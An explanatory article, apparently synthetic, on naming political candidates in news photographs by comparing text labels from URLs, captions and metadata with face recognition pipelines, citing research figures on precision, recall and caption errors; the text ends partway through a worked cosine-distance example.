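# Identifying political candidates in news photographs: text labels and face recognition compared

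## Finding out who is shown in a news photograph

A newspaper reader can identify a political candidate in a photograph at a glance, usually with the caption's help. Researchers who study press coverage, and the newsrooms and archives that store pictures, need software because they have to identify candidates in hundreds of thousands of files. The software can take a name from text attached to the picture, such as its caption or web address, or it can compare the face with photographs of known politicians, and the two methods make different kinds of mistakes.

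In *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation*, Mosaffa, Rafieian and Yoganarasimhan (2025) asked whether American news sites choose more flattering pictures of the politicians they favour, treating a smile as the sign of a favourable portrayal. They studied 30 prominent politicians and 20 outlets from 2011 to 2021. For each pairing of politician and outlet, they ran ten Google image searches on the politician's name, each limited to that outlet's site and a two-year window, and aimed for 80 articles per search. The searches returned 287,275 images.

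Many of those images were unsuitable. Some showed a scene from the story with no politician in it. Others showed the wrong politician, since a search for Joe Biden can return a picture of Donald Trump, and several showed more than one. Mosaffa and colleagues therefore used software to keep only pictures with a single face, so that each image reflected an editor's choice about one person. They then checked each face against a model they had built from 20 hand-picked photographs of each politician. This left 63,188 images, about 22% of the original set. The 78% removed is not an error rate for the name search, because it includes group pictures that correctly show the politician searched for.

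Checking who is shown matters because every later measurement depends on the name. If a picture filed under Biden shows a smiling Trump, the smile counts for the wrong man and the wrong party.

A collection with a target of 80 articles per search is badly suited to measuring how often each candidate appears. That requires everything an outlet published, or a fair sample of it. Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020) had something close to this for television in *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV News*. They looked for faces every three seconds in 244,038 hours of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, and found that Trump was on screen for 342 hours between January and May 2016, compared with 130 hours for Ted Cruz, his closest Republican rival.

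### Who needs the names, and why people cannot supply them all

The most obvious reason to identify candidates in news photographs is to study media bias. Scholars were counting newspaper photographs of candidates, and judging by eye how favourable they were, decades before software could help. News organisations have a more practical interest in finding and licensing their pictures. The IPTC, a body of news providers and software vendors that has set standards for news metadata since 1979, points out that accurate descriptions let people and programs search for pictures, which brings in licensing income. A picture desk that searches its archive for a candidate's name will miss any photograph that lacks that label.

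Journalists and the public want such data too. Hong and colleagues put their television data online as a search tool. Some 2,600 people used it in about two weeks of logging, and 43% of the charts they made plotted the screen time of public figures. Fact-checkers usually work on one picture at a time and want to know whether it shows the politician named in a viral post. For them, a single wrong name can mean a false public accusation, whereas a researcher with 60,000 pictures can tolerate some errors if they don't affect one candidate more than another.

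People are good at recognising politicians. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026) studied how five German parties and their leading candidates used Instagram in the two weeks before the 2021 federal election. They gave 13 annotators a manual with photographs of each politician and had them label faces in 1,171 stories (posts that vanish after 24 hours) and 735 permanent posts. Two people labelled each story, a second person checked 30% of the posts, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. Agreement between annotators was high. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.86 for stories and 0.94 for posts.

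That hand-coding covered fewer than 2,000 items and five faces. Kwak and An (2016), in *Revealing the Hidden Patterns of News Photos*, worked with more than two million news photographs from a single month. At ten seconds a picture, one person would need over 5,500 hours to label them, or roughly three years of full-time work. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2018), in *Image as Data*, wrote that political scientists now have more images than any one team can analyse by hand. In a later version of the article, they added that older studies used so few pictures because human coders are slow and expensive and interpret the same image differently. The German agreement figures suggest that coders differ more when judging a portrayal than when naming a face. Software does not remove the need for hand-coding, because someone still has to label a sample of pictures by eye to measure the software's accuracy.

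### Names from text and names from faces

A text label is a name that someone gives to a picture based on its accompanying text, without examining the face. The method searches the text for politicians' names and returns any it finds. Joo and Steinert-Threlkeld explain why this is much easier than working from the image. A program can find the word "Trump" by comparing strings, but a single pixel means nothing, and software has to process a huge number of them to reach the point where text analysis begins.

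The text can come from several places, and people write it for different purposes. The image URL is the web address of the picture file itself, as distinct from the address of the article that uses it, and it often contains a file name with a few descriptive words. Kwak and An labelled presidential candidates from such addresses, and named face verification as an alternative. Other text sits in the page or inside the file as metadata, for which the IPTC guide sets out separate fields:

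- The **caption**, which the standard calls the description, covers who is in the picture, what is happening and why. It can include people's names and their roles in the action.
- **Alt text** is a brief account of the image's purpose and meaning for people who cannot see it. Screen-reading software speaks it aloud, and web pages often keep it out of sight.
- **Keywords** are search terms, and they cover both what is visible and the concepts that go with it.
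- **Person Shown in the Image** holds the names of people in the picture.

Only the last of these fields is meant to record who is shown in the picture, which is what a researcher on candidate coverage needs to know. A candidate's name among the keywords may mean only that the picture is related to the candidate. All the fields depend on what an editor, a photographer or a file-naming system entered, and the method cannot use a field that was left empty.

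Face recognition compares the faces in a photograph with a reference gallery, a set of labelled photographs of known people, and returns a name from the gallery or "unknown". Achmann-Denkler and colleagues, for example, assembled about 15 photographs of each leading candidate. Their software turned every face into a list of numbers, found the closest face in the gallery, and accepted the match only if the two were similar enough. The method works without a caption or a meaningful file name. However, it can only name people in the gallery, whereas a text search can find any name that an editor typed.

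People combine text labels and face recognition. Mosaffa and colleagues used a text search to propose a name and face recognition to confirm it. Archives can also use face recognition to produce the text labels. The World Bank's *Chapter 11 Images*, a guide for people who catalogue pictures, lists face detection and person identification among the ways of adding to an image's metadata. A name in an archive's metadata may therefore be a prediction from face recognition software, and anyone who uses that metadata to check a face recognition system should first find out where the names came from.

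### Detection, verification and identification

People use "face recognition" loosely for several tasks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests this kind of software, treats these tasks separately. Each can be used to answer a different question about a news photograph.

| Task | Question | What the software returns |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Where are the faces in this picture? | The location of each face, with no names |
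| Face verification (1:1) | Do these two images show the same person? | Yes or no |
| Face identification (1:N) | Which of these known people is this, if any? | A name, or "unknown" |

Software must detect a face before it can compare it with others. NIST describes detection as reporting the locations of faces in an image. Detection alone is enough for some research questions, such as how many people stand around a candidate. NIST's example of verification is a passport check, where the software tests the identity that the traveller claims. Its example of a one-to-many search is criminal identification, where the police have a face but no name.

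A news photograph can call for either verification or identification. If a caption or search query supplies a name, the researcher only needs to verify it. When there is no usable text, the software has to identify the face, which is harder because each person added to the gallery is another person a stranger might resemble. In early trials, Achmann-Denkler and colleagues got fewer false matches when they compared pictures from a party's accounts only with that party's candidate than when they compared them with the candidates of all five parties.

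"Unknown" is an important answer, because most news pictures contain people nobody is looking for. Hong and colleagues detected 263 million faces in ten years of cable news. The 1,260 people they could name who had at least ten hours of screen time accounted for 47% of those faces. The rest belonged to people with less screen time or people the software could not name. A system that had to choose a famous name for every face would have recorded many politicians who were not there.

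### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a candidate appears in 100 pictures in a collection. A method puts the candidate's name on 90 pictures, and 80 of those labels are correct. The other 10 are false positives, pictures of somebody else that carry the candidate's name. The method also missed 20 pictures of the candidate, which are false negatives.

Precision is the share of the labels that are correct: 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of the true appearances that the method found: 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

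F1 = 2 × (0.89 × 0.80) / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so it is high only when both are high. If a candidate appeared in 100 of 10,000 pictures, a program that put the candidate's name on every picture would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.01 and an F1 of about 0.02.

In the first example, a researcher who only counted labels would report 90 appearances instead of 100. The total is only 10% too low, even though the method made 30 mistakes, because wrong labels partly offset missed appearances. If there were 100 labels and 80 were correct, the total would be exactly right, but one label in five would still be wrong. That might do little harm in a study of how often a candidate appears, but in a study of smiles, a fifth of the faces would belong to other people.

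Averages over all candidates can also hide poor recognition of one of them. When Achmann-Denkler and colleagues ran FaceNet512, an open-source face recognition model, on the Instagram stories, its recall for the Green candidate Annalena Baerbock was only 0.50, with an F1 of 0.66. Those figures imply a precision above 0.9, so nearly all the pictures labelled as Baerbock did show her, but the model missed half of her appearances. Anyone comparing the raw counts between parties could have wrongly concluded that the Greens had chosen to show their candidate less often.

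### Mentioned, named as pictured, and visible

A politician can be mentioned in an article, named in the text as someone in the photograph, or visible in the photograph itself. Any one of these can be true without the others.

News articles mention far more people than their photographs show. Kwak and An found that, among photographs with people in them, between 66.5% (Fox News) and 75.7% (BBC) showed one person, while between 5.3% (Reuters) and 45.9% (BBC) of articles mentioned only one. An article about a primary race, for example, may discuss four candidates but show only one. Kwak and An's database listed everyone an article mentioned, so they did not use that list to label the pictures.

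Captions are closer to the picture, but a name in a caption does not prove that the person is shown. *Weakly Supervised Face Naming with Symmetry-Enhanced Contrastive Loss* (2022) includes a news photograph whose caption contains the names of two Republican politicians, Elizabeth Dole and Jesse Helms, but only Dole is in the picture. In an example from *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning* (2023), the caption contains a man's name, but the picture shows only a building. Both captions could still be correct, because captions explain the story as well as the scene, and the story can involve people who were somewhere else when the picture was taken.

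Conversely, the text often leaves out people who are visible in crowded pictures. The German campaign stories that contained any faces had four on average, and a caption writer has no reason to list aides and bystanders. A visible politician's face is also not always recognisable. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues found that software struggled with candidates who wore masks or stood far from the camera. Software also detects some faces of people who are not at the scene. Hong and colleagues note that their television detections included faces in still graphics.

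Recording these facts separately lets researchers measure how they relate. Hong and colleagues recorded the words on the soundtrack separately from the faces on the screen, so they could measure how closely television tied Hillary Clinton to the controversy over her private email server. In 2015 and 2016, her face was on screen during 11% of the mentions of "email", almost six times the overall rate of 1.9%.

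## Naming people from image addresses, metadata and captions

A name in the text attached to a photograph is evidence that the person appears in the photograph, and the strength of that evidence depends on who wrote the text and why. The simplest text to use is the image URL, which a program can read without downloading the picture.

### Extracting a name from an image URL

Kwak and An give an example from CNN, in which the address ends with this file name:

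`160117095426-bernie-sanders-gun-liability-corporations-reversal-sotu-00000000-large-169.jpg`

The first twelve digits look like a date and time, 09:54:26 on 17 January 2016. The words that follow summarise the story, Bernie Sanders's change of position on the legal liability of gun companies. "Sotu" is probably *State of the Union*, CNN's Sunday interview programme, since 17 January was a Sunday. The ending gives the size of this copy and its aspect ratio, 16:9.

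To extract a name, a program can follow these steps:

1. Keep only the text after the last slash and remove ".jpg".
2. Change it to lower case and split it at the hyphens.
3. Discard the numbers and the words that describe size.
4. Compare the remaining words with a list of candidates' names. Here, "bernie" followed by "sanders" matches one entry.
5. Count the candidates found. If there is one, the picture gets that name. If there are none, it stays unlabelled. If there are several, the researcher has to decide what to do with it.

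Step 4 needs a rule about surnames, but Kwak and An do not describe theirs. If a program accepts a surname alone, it will label pictures of Bill or Chelsea Clinton as Hillary Clinton and may mistake the city of Santa Cruz for Ted Cruz, but if it requires the full name, it will miss a file called "clinton-rally-iowa". One compromise is to accept a lone surname unless a different first name comes directly before it, although this rule would still match "clinton-foundation" to Hillary Clinton.

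Whatever the rule, the label applies to the whole picture. If a file named after Sanders contains three faces, the address doesn't show which one is his.

### Candidates on CNN and Fox News in January 2016

Kwak and An took their pictures from GDELT, an open database that monitors online news in more than 100 languages. GDELT had just begun to publish an index of news images, along with each image's results from Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels objects, finds faces and estimates their emotions. The index did not include the names of the people shown.

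GDELT's companion database listed everyone an article mentioned, so Kwak and An instead searched image URLs for the names of Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders, Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Ted Cruz.

| | CNN | Fox News |
|---|---|---|
| Images that Google's service labelled "person" | 556 | 219 |
| Images with a candidate's name in the URL | 355 (64%) | 88 (40%) |
| Images with several candidates' names | 73 | 6 |

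The second row may include the images with several names. If it does, 282 CNN images and 82 Fox News images had exactly one candidate's name. Kwak and An dropped the images with several names because Google's labels described the whole picture, which made it impossible to tell which candidate a label applied to.

Google's software often mislabelled politicians as "athlete" when they were in a victory pose or in sharp focus against a blurred background, so Kwak and An treated the label as a rough sign of a flattering picture. The label appeared on 1.9% of Sanders's CNN pictures and none of his Fox News pictures. For the other four candidates, the figures ranged from 17.6% to 25% on CNN and from 6.3% to 33.3% on Fox News.

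These percentages are based on very few pictures. One "athlete" among 53 photographs would produce Sanders's 1.9%. Fox News had fewer than 18 labelled pictures per candidate on average, and one picture out of 16 would produce Cruz's 6.3%.

Kwak and An also compared how often the candidates' faces expressed joy. On CNN, Clinton's face expressed joy in 9 of 34 cases and Sanders's in none of 29. On sites outside the 500 most popular, Sanders's face expressed joy in 841 of 2,646 cases (31.8%). According to a statistical test, the probability of a gap that large between CNN and these sites arising by chance is about 2 in 100,000. However, the test assumes that the 29 CNN cases are independent. Kwak and An acknowledge that some images appeared in several articles and that their study counted each use separately, so an unsmiling portrait that CNN ran in ten stories would count as ten cases.

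They reported no error rate for the names. The 64% and 40% in the table do not measure recall, because many of the unlabelled pictures presumably showed people who were not running for president.

### How image URLs mislead

Some outlets use file names that contain no words. GDELT Project's *Contextualizing Television Imagery With Reverse Web Image Search* follows one photograph of a protest across several news sites in 2020. CNN's file name included "defund-the-police-protester", but the matching file names at MSN, Yahoo and the Canadian broadcaster CTV were only strings of letters and numbers, so a program looking for people's names in them would have had no words to search.

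The same problem probably affected Kwak and An's figures. Their count of joyful faces across seven outlets included no faces of Clinton from the BBC and none of Sanders from Reuters, though each outlet had more than 3,000 records for the month before the first primary votes. Unreadable file names are a more likely explanation than a complete absence of one of the two leading Democrats. The gap between CNN's 64% and Fox News's 40% could also come from different naming habits, different subjects or both.

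When file names contain words, they may describe the story rather than the picture. In the Sanders example, "gun liability" is the topic of an interview, not something a photograph can show. An editor who names files this way could put a candidate's name on a picture of an empty debate stage or a rival's supporters. Kwak and An reduced this risk by using only images in which Google's software had found a person, but that person could have been someone other than the candidate.

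Reused photographs cause further problems. The CNN protest picture appeared on pages published between 24 June and 14 July 2020 about gun sales, police budgets, rising crime and an attack on police cars. In many cases it was a small inset that linked to another story. A program that collects every image on a page will collect insets too, and may attach them to unrelated articles. CNN also kept the picture in several sizes, with addresses that differed only in an ending such as "medium-plus" or "large", so counting distinct addresses would count one photograph several times. Removing the size ending solves that for a single site, but finding copies across sites requires comparing the images themselves.

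A site may also block programs from downloading its pictures. All 2,072 records from the *Quad-City Times*, an Iowa newspaper that had endorsed Sanders, contained only the paper's logo. The URL might still have contained a candidate's name, but the image had no face whose expression could be analyzed.

### Names from search engines

Researchers can also label images by searching for a politician's name and applying that name to every image returned. *Same Candidates, Different Faces*, Peng's study of the 2016 presidential race, used Google image search with queries such as "Hillary Clinton site:nytimes.com", which limits results to one outlet. Searches for Clinton and Trump across seven news sites returned 14,955 images.

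The query works even when the file name is meaningless, because a search engine can use other text on the page. But that text can bring up the wrong person, since a page about a debate between Clinton and Trump is relevant to both names, whichever of them is in the photograph. In addition to the query, Peng used Microsoft's face recognition service to find the candidates' faces in the results, and Mosaffa and colleagues later checked their search results against reference photographs. The pictures returned and their order also depend on the search engine, so the same query may produce a different collection a month later.

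Reverse image search looks for copies of a picture on the web. The GDELT Project tried this on the protest photograph, which it had found in an MSNBC broadcast of 8 June 2020. Someone cropped the photograph out of the television frame and sent it to Google Cloud Vision, which returned a list of topics that often accompany the image online and the addresses of pages with full or partial copies.

The topics included "Demonstration", "Killing of George Floyd" and "Crowd", each with a score. They also included "Cable News Network", which published the picture but is not visible in it. If the photograph had shown a senator, the list might well have included the senator's name, but it might also have included the name of an opponent who featured in the same stories. One matching page, on the website of Karen Bass, a member of Congress, had a title about her appearance at a virtual town hall. A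 program that took names from page titles would have labelled this picture of a street protest as Karen Bass.

The addresses were more useful. One copy, on the site DNyuz, still had the photographer's description in the file, with the place, the date (2 June 2020) and the photographer's name. For a picture of a politician, such a description would often include the politician's name. The method suits older pictures better than new ones. GDELT ran its search more than a month after the broadcast, when many sites had copied and captioned the image, and noted that a search on the day might have found much less.

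### The "person shown" field

The IPTC field for people shown in the picture can hold several names. Exiv2, a software library for reading and writing image metadata, calls this field "PersonInImage" and treats the names as an unordered list. If a photo has three names and three faces, the list doesn't show which name belongs to which face, so a researcher who wants to measure one politician's expression still has to find the right face.

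The bigger problem is that the "person shown" field seldom reaches the public web. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) checks each month whether news publishers keep the metadata in their photographs. On 1 November 2026 it covered 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries, and only 9.9% contained any IPTC metadata. It scores the fields for creator, copyright, caption and credit line, so it has no figure for "person shown". But the share of these images with a name in that field cannot be higher than 9.9%, and is probably far lower.

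The shortage dates back to at least 2019. IPTC (2019) cited a survey in which the image-tracking company Imatag looked at more than 50,000 images on over 750 editorial websites and found that 80% of the images had no metadata. The two samples differ too much to show a trend.

Collections taken directly from an agency or a newspaper's archive are more promising. According to IPTC's *About the Standard*, the fields grew out of a format it developed in 1990 for exchanging news, and agencies have a commercial reason to fill them in for their customers. A researcher using such a collection should count how often the field contains a name, for each agency and year, before treating an empty field as a sign that no politician is present.

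### Matching the names in a caption to faces

Captions are more common than "person shown" fields and usually give more information than file names. A caption may name people who are not in the picture, so a program has to find the names in the caption, detect the faces in the picture and decide which name, if any, belongs to each face.

In *Names and Faces*, Berg, Berg and colleagues used captions to name faces in news pictures. They started with about half a million captioned pictures collected from Yahoo News over roughly two years in the early 2000s. Their detector could find only people looking more or less towards the camera, and they kept only clearly detected faces at least 86 pixels wide and high, which left 44,773. They discarded about 10,000 whose eyes, nose and mouth they could not line up reliably, and about 4,300 more from pictures with no name in the caption. The remaining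 30,281 faces belonged to some 3,000 people.

They had no reference gallery, so the program had to learn what each person looked like from the captions themselves. It turned every face into a list of numbers and repeated two steps:

1. For each picture, choose the most plausible assignment of names to faces, given what each named person currently seems to look like.
2. For each name, average the faces that now carry it, and use the result as the new estimate of that person's appearance.

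If "Colin Powell" appears in hundreds of captions, his face recurs in those pictures while the other faces vary, so the average of the faces moves towards his.

In the first step, each face can take at most one name and each name at most one face. Any face or name can also go to "null", meaning it has no match. In one example, a picture from the celebration of Vancouver's successful Olympic bid, the software detected two faces and two supposed names, "John Furlong" and "Winter Olympics". There are seven possible assignments: one with no matches, four with one match and two with two. The program correctly matched Furlong to one face and left the other face and "Winter Olympics" unmatched. With five faces and five names there would be 1,546 possibilities, which a computer can still check one by one.

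To choose between them, the program multiplies several probabilities together. In simplified form:

score = P(face | name) for each matched pair × P(face) for each unnamed face × P(pictured | wording) for each matched name × P(not pictured | wording) for each unmatched name

The first term is high when a face is close to the current average for that name, and falls along a bell curve as the distance grows. The second is a constant, so a face that is far from the average for every name in the caption scores better with no name than with a wrong one. The last two terms come from the language of the caption, and Berg and colleagues ran the program with and without them.

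They tested it on 1,000 randomly chosen faces that they had labelled by hand. Using appearance alone, the program labelled 67% correctly. Adding the language of the caption raised this to 78%, a gain well beyond the margin of error of about three points. Both results came from taking the single best assignment for each picture in step 1. When the program instead averaged over all possible assignments, weighted by probability, accuracy from appearance alone fell to 56%.

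The 78% comes from a fairly favourable set of faces, which excludes people in profile, small faces and anyone in a picture whose caption contained no name. If the software missed a person's name in the caption, Berg and colleagues counted "null" as the correct answer for that face. Their figure therefore measures how well the program matched the names it had found, and a researcher who wants every appearance of a candidate will probably miss more than the figure suggests.

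### What the wording of a caption reveals

Berg and colleagues' program also learned which wording suggests that a named person is in the picture. A name was more likely to belong to someone pictured if it came near the beginning of the caption, especially if it came first. A present-tense verb straight after the name also made this more likely. In a caption about the tennis player Jennifer Capriati, who "returns the ball to her Ukrainian opponent Julia Vakulenko", both cues favour Capriati, and the program gave her name to the face. Markers such as "(L)" and "(R)", for left and right, were somewhat useful too.

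They then tried using "(L)" and "(R)" to decide which face a name belonged to. This improved accuracy by only 0.3%. About one name in ten had such a marker, and the program had already matched most of those correctly.

The language model can also work without the picture. Berg and colleagues took 430 captions and marked whether each named person was visible. Of the names, 67% belonged to someone in the picture, so assuming that every named person was visible would have been wrong for a third of them. The better of their two language models classified roughly 85% of the names correctly from the wording alone. It was right about 91% of the names of visible people (its recall) and 75% of the other names, which implies a precision of about 0.88.

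The software in that test sometimes mistook phrases such as "U.S. Open" for people. A researcher studying politicians can avoid this error by using a fixed list of candidates. Other errors are harder to prevent. One caption began with the food company Kraft and named the lawyer Stephen Joseph only in its second sentence. Joseph was the person in the photograph, and the caption included the words "shown above", but the model classified him as not pictured because his name came so late.

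Campaign captions are often written in a similar way. One caption in the collection began with a poll in which California's governor, Gray Davis, led his Republican challenger, Bill Simon. The description of the photograph, which showed Davis talking to reporters, came in a later sentence. A simple search for names would have labelled the picture with both candidates, but Berg and colleagues' program found one face and correctly named it as Davis.

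### Names without faces and faces without names

In *Weakly Supervised Face Naming with Symmetry-Enhanced Contrastive Loss*, Qu, Tuytelaars and Moens use the term null link for a name with no matching face in the picture, or a face whose name is not in the text. They say null links are extremely common in news. The 10,976 pictures in their main test set had an average of 1.97 names and 1.32 detected faces, so at least a third of the names had no detected face to match. That agrees with Berg and colleagues' result, but it is not independent evidence, because the test set comes from the same Yahoo News pictures.

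*Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning*, by the same three researchers, counts names and faces in two much larger collections of captioned news images, GoodNews (462,642 images) and NYTimes800k (792,971 images). In both, 68% of captions contained a person's name, and between 11% and 12% of all images had a name in the caption but no face. This means that about one in six of the images with a named person in the caption showed no face. The researchers found no images with a face but no name in the caption. That is hard to believe of more than a million news photographs, and probably reflects which faces the makers of the two collections chose to record.

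Captions sometimes leave out the names of politicians in a photograph. At the presidential inauguration in January 2017, Senator Amy Klobuchar took a selfie with fellow senators John McCain and Bernie Sanders. According to BuzzFeed News' *People Are Pissed After A Female Senator Was Just Called A "Woman"*, the original caption from the picture agency Getty Images named both men but called Klobuchar only "a woman". News organisations across the country received the photograph with that caption. Caption matching could not have labelled her face correctly, because the caption did not include her name.

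To handle null links, Qu and her co-authors trained a neural network that converts faces and names into lists of numbers and learns to place a person's face near that person's name. They gave it no examples of correct matches, and trained it only to fit the names in a caption better to the faces in that caption's picture than to the faces in other pictures. They added a "no name" option to every caption and trained the network in both directions, from faces to names and from names to faces. Training in only one direction, without a further term that makes the two directions agree, cut the F1 score to about 40%.

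The best version reached an F1 of 82% on the whole test set, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. It made no mistakes on pictures with one face and one name, but on pictures with at least two faces, its F1 was 66.9% and its precision was 64%, meaning more than a third of its links were wrong.

That perfect score came from an easy set from which the researchers had removed null links, so they already knew that the one face belonged to the one name. A researcher with a new collection wouldn't know that, because a picture might show Elizabeth Dole's campaign manager above a caption that names only Dole.

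### Newer ways of choosing between names

Recent work uses general AI models for the same task. *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (2025), a study of how to detect manipulated news, uses two models to identify the face in each picture. Qwen2.5 extracts the names from the news text, then Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, is asked which of those people is in the picture. It can answer "NONE", the equivalent of null. Because the model is asked for a single name, the method suits portraits better than group photographs.

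Another approach matches a face directly to written names. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) tested models trained on pictures and text together, which represent both in the same numerical space. The researchers encoded each name in phrases such as "a photo of [name]" and looked for the name closest to the face. With 500 names, the best model, CLIP, ranked the right one first 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. Choosing between the two or three names in a caption should be easier. But the method depends on the model having learned to connect that person's face and name, which is much more likely for a president than for a first-time city council candidate.

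The text can also narrow an ordinary face search. *What, When, and How* (2026) reports a test on films in which accepting only matches with characters named in the accompanying description raised precision from 46.7% to 83.9% but lowered recall from 71.7% to 65.7%.

Most of this research uses English captions, and cues such as "(L)" or a present-tense verb after a name may not work in other languages. In *MUNIChus*, Chen, Plum and colleagues (2026) assembled news pictures, articles and captions in nine languages, including Sinhala and Urdu. They built the collection to test how well models write captions, a task that proved difficult for more than 20 models. It could also be used to test whether methods for reading captions work in languages other than English.

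### When the caption is wrong

All these methods rely on the caption being accurate. In February 2020, BBC Parliament's on-screen caption misidentified the Labour MP Marsha de Cordova as Dawn Butler, another Black Labour MP, while de Cordova spoke in the House of Commons. The *Evening Standard* illustrated its story about the mistake with a photograph meant to show de Cordova, but it showed a third Black Labour MP, Bell Ribeiro-Addy. The newspaper apologised and explained that Getty Images had supplied the picture with the wrong caption (The Voice, *Evening Standard and BBC told to 'hire black journalists' after MP mix-up*, 2020).

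Getty told BBC News (*Caption mix-ups 'show lack of respect' for black MPs*) that it had corrected the caption on its website and notified its customers as soon as the newspaper alerted it. It described such errors as relatively rare but gave no figures. Ribeiro-Addy said this "happens all the time with us". If she is right, caption errors affect some politicians more than others, and a low average error rate would hide that difference.

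A second person checking the caption may not catch the mistake. The news agency AFP misidentified Mark Zuckerberg's executive assistant as his wife, Priscilla Chan, after both the photographer and the editor mistook one woman for the other. AFP's deputy chief editor for North America told iMediaEthics that the agency issued corrections the same evening (*AFP mixes up Mark Zuckerberg's executive assistant Andrea Besmehn with his wife*).

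Corrections can also confuse a program that searches for names. At the BAFTA film awards in February 2025, AFP labelled a photograph of the British musician Daniel Blumberg as the Russian actor Yuriy Borisov. The corrected caption, on the page Getty Images' *CORRECTION / BRITAIN-ENTERTAINMENT-FILM-AWARDS-BAFTA* (2025), gives Blumberg's name first but includes an instruction to customers to replace "Russian actor Yuriy Borisov" in their systems. The page address still contains Borisov's name. A simple text search would label the picture with both men's names, and a search of the page address alone would find only the wrong one. A researcher can avoid this by looking for captions that begin with "CORRECTION" and removing the text of the notice before searching for names.

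## How face recognition matches a face to a candidate

Face recognition works from the picture instead of the text. Most systems follow the same steps:

1. The researcher builds a reference gallery of the politicians to look for.
2. Software finds every face in the news picture and draws a box around it.
3. It rotates and scales each face to a standard position and crops away the rest of the picture.
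4. A neural network turns the face into an embedding, a list of numbers.
5. The software measures the distance between that embedding and those in the gallery.
6. It compares the smallest distance with a threshold.
7. If the distance is below the threshold, the face gets the name of the nearest person in the gallery. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown".

Girbau, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Face Detection, Tracking, and Classification from Large-Scale News Archives*, built a system of this kind for television news. They looked for 53 people on US cable news, nearly all of them politicians, and 41 Japanese politicians who had led a party between 2001 and 2021. For each person, they downloaded only three to five photographs from the web. They tested the system on more than 33,000 hand-labelled faces.

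### Finding and straightening the face

Girbau and colleagues tried three face detectors on the same television frames. The best, YOLO5-face, missed 0.81% of the labelled faces, and the worst, MTCNN, missed 5.54%. Hong and colleagues, who used MTCNN to study cable news, applied a stricter test. They checked it against every visible face in a sample of frames and found that it missed about a quarter. Many of the missed faces were small and in the background of crowd scenes such as rallies, so missing them has little effect on a count of candidates' appearances but would make a count of the crowd unreliable.

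Detection also ties each name to a particular face, so researchers can study who appears together in the same frame. In *Double-Edged Sword of Mediated Visibility*, Dietrich, Ko and Shiran (2026) used face recognition on 695,464 segments of CNN and Fox News and found that congresswomen appeared disproportionately in split-screen shots rather than alone.

Alignment makes faces easier to compare, because without it a network could treat a tilted head as a different face. In *Understanding Videos with Face Recognition*, Lisena, Laaksonen and Troncy describe how a system for French television archives aligns faces. Their detector marks the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. The software then rotates the picture until the eyes are level, and scales it so that they sit 35% and 65% of the way across a square of 256 by 256 pixels. Rotation cannot turn a profile into a frontal view, though,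 and Lisena and colleagues found their system's predictions for side-on faces unreliable.

The face crop can be small. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) shrank face crops to 112 pixels across and found that the embeddings from most networks barely changed.

### How a network learns to compute embeddings

An embedding is useful only if two photographs of the same person produce similar numbers despite differences in lighting, expression and age. The network learns to do this from millions of labelled faces, not from hand-written rules.

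Müller-Budack, Pustu-Iren and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Person Relations in Image Data of the Internet Archive*, used a simple form of training to build a neural network for finding politicians in archived news pages. They trained it on 8.5 million photographs of about 100,000 people to predict which person each face belonged to. After every batch of 64 photographs, the training program slightly adjusted the network's settings to make the correct answers more likely. After 500,000 batches, they removed the last layer, which chose among the 100,000 names. The remaining network could turn any face, including one it had not been trained on, into a list of numbers. On a standard test, comparing these lists showed whether two photographs were of the same person with 98% accuracy.

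Girbau and colleagues used FaceNet, a 2015 method in which a neural network converts each face into a list of numbers, 512 in the version they used. The network learns from three photographs at a time, two of the same person and one of somebody else. Training adjusts it until the lists for the same person are closer together than the lists for different people, by a set margin. Only the distances between whole lists are meaningful, as no single number represents a feature such as nose width or eye colour.

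Three to five photographs of a politician can be enough because this training has already taught the network how faces differ in general. The gallery only has to show where one person's face lies among the others.

Newer networks have replaced FaceNet as the usual choice in face recognition research. In August 2026, Hurtik and Sochor based their main results on four of them: ArcFace, LVFace, TopoFR and EdgeFace. ArcFace is trained to guess names, as Müller-Budack and colleagues' network was, but its training requires a wider gap between the representations of different people. *LVFace* (2025) adapts large vision models to faces. EdgeFace is a small network and was the weakest of the four in Hurtik and Sochor's tests.

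Political researchers have been slower to adopt newer networks. In an April 2026 paper, Achmann-Denkler and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a specialised model that was a version of FaceNet. Most published error rates for politicians therefore come from older networks, and a current one would probably make fewer errors. Girbau and colleagues found that even moving to a newer version of FaceNet improved their results.

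### Measuring distance and choosing a threshold

Girbau and colleagues compare embeddings by cosine distance. For two embeddings **a** and **b**, the formula is:

d(**a**, **b**) = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ × ‖**b**‖)

The top of the fraction, **a** · **b**, means multiplying each number in **a** by the number in the same position in **b**, then adding the results. ‖**a**‖ is the length of **a**, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

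Suppose embeddings had three numbers instead of 512. The gallery holds one photograph of Candidate A, with embedding (2, 2, 1), and one of Candidate B, with embedding (1, −2, 2). A news picture contains two faces, with embeddings (2, 1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2). All four embeddings have a length of 3, so the bottom of the fraction is always 9.

| Comparison | **a** · **b** | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
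| First face and Candidate A | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 1 − 8/9 = 0.11 |
| First face and Candidate B | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 | 1 − 4/9 = 0.56 |
| Second face and Candidate A | −2 + 4 + 2 = 4 | 1 − 4/9 = 0.56 |
| Second face and Candidate B | −1 − 4 + 4 = −1 | 1 + 1/9 = 1.11 |

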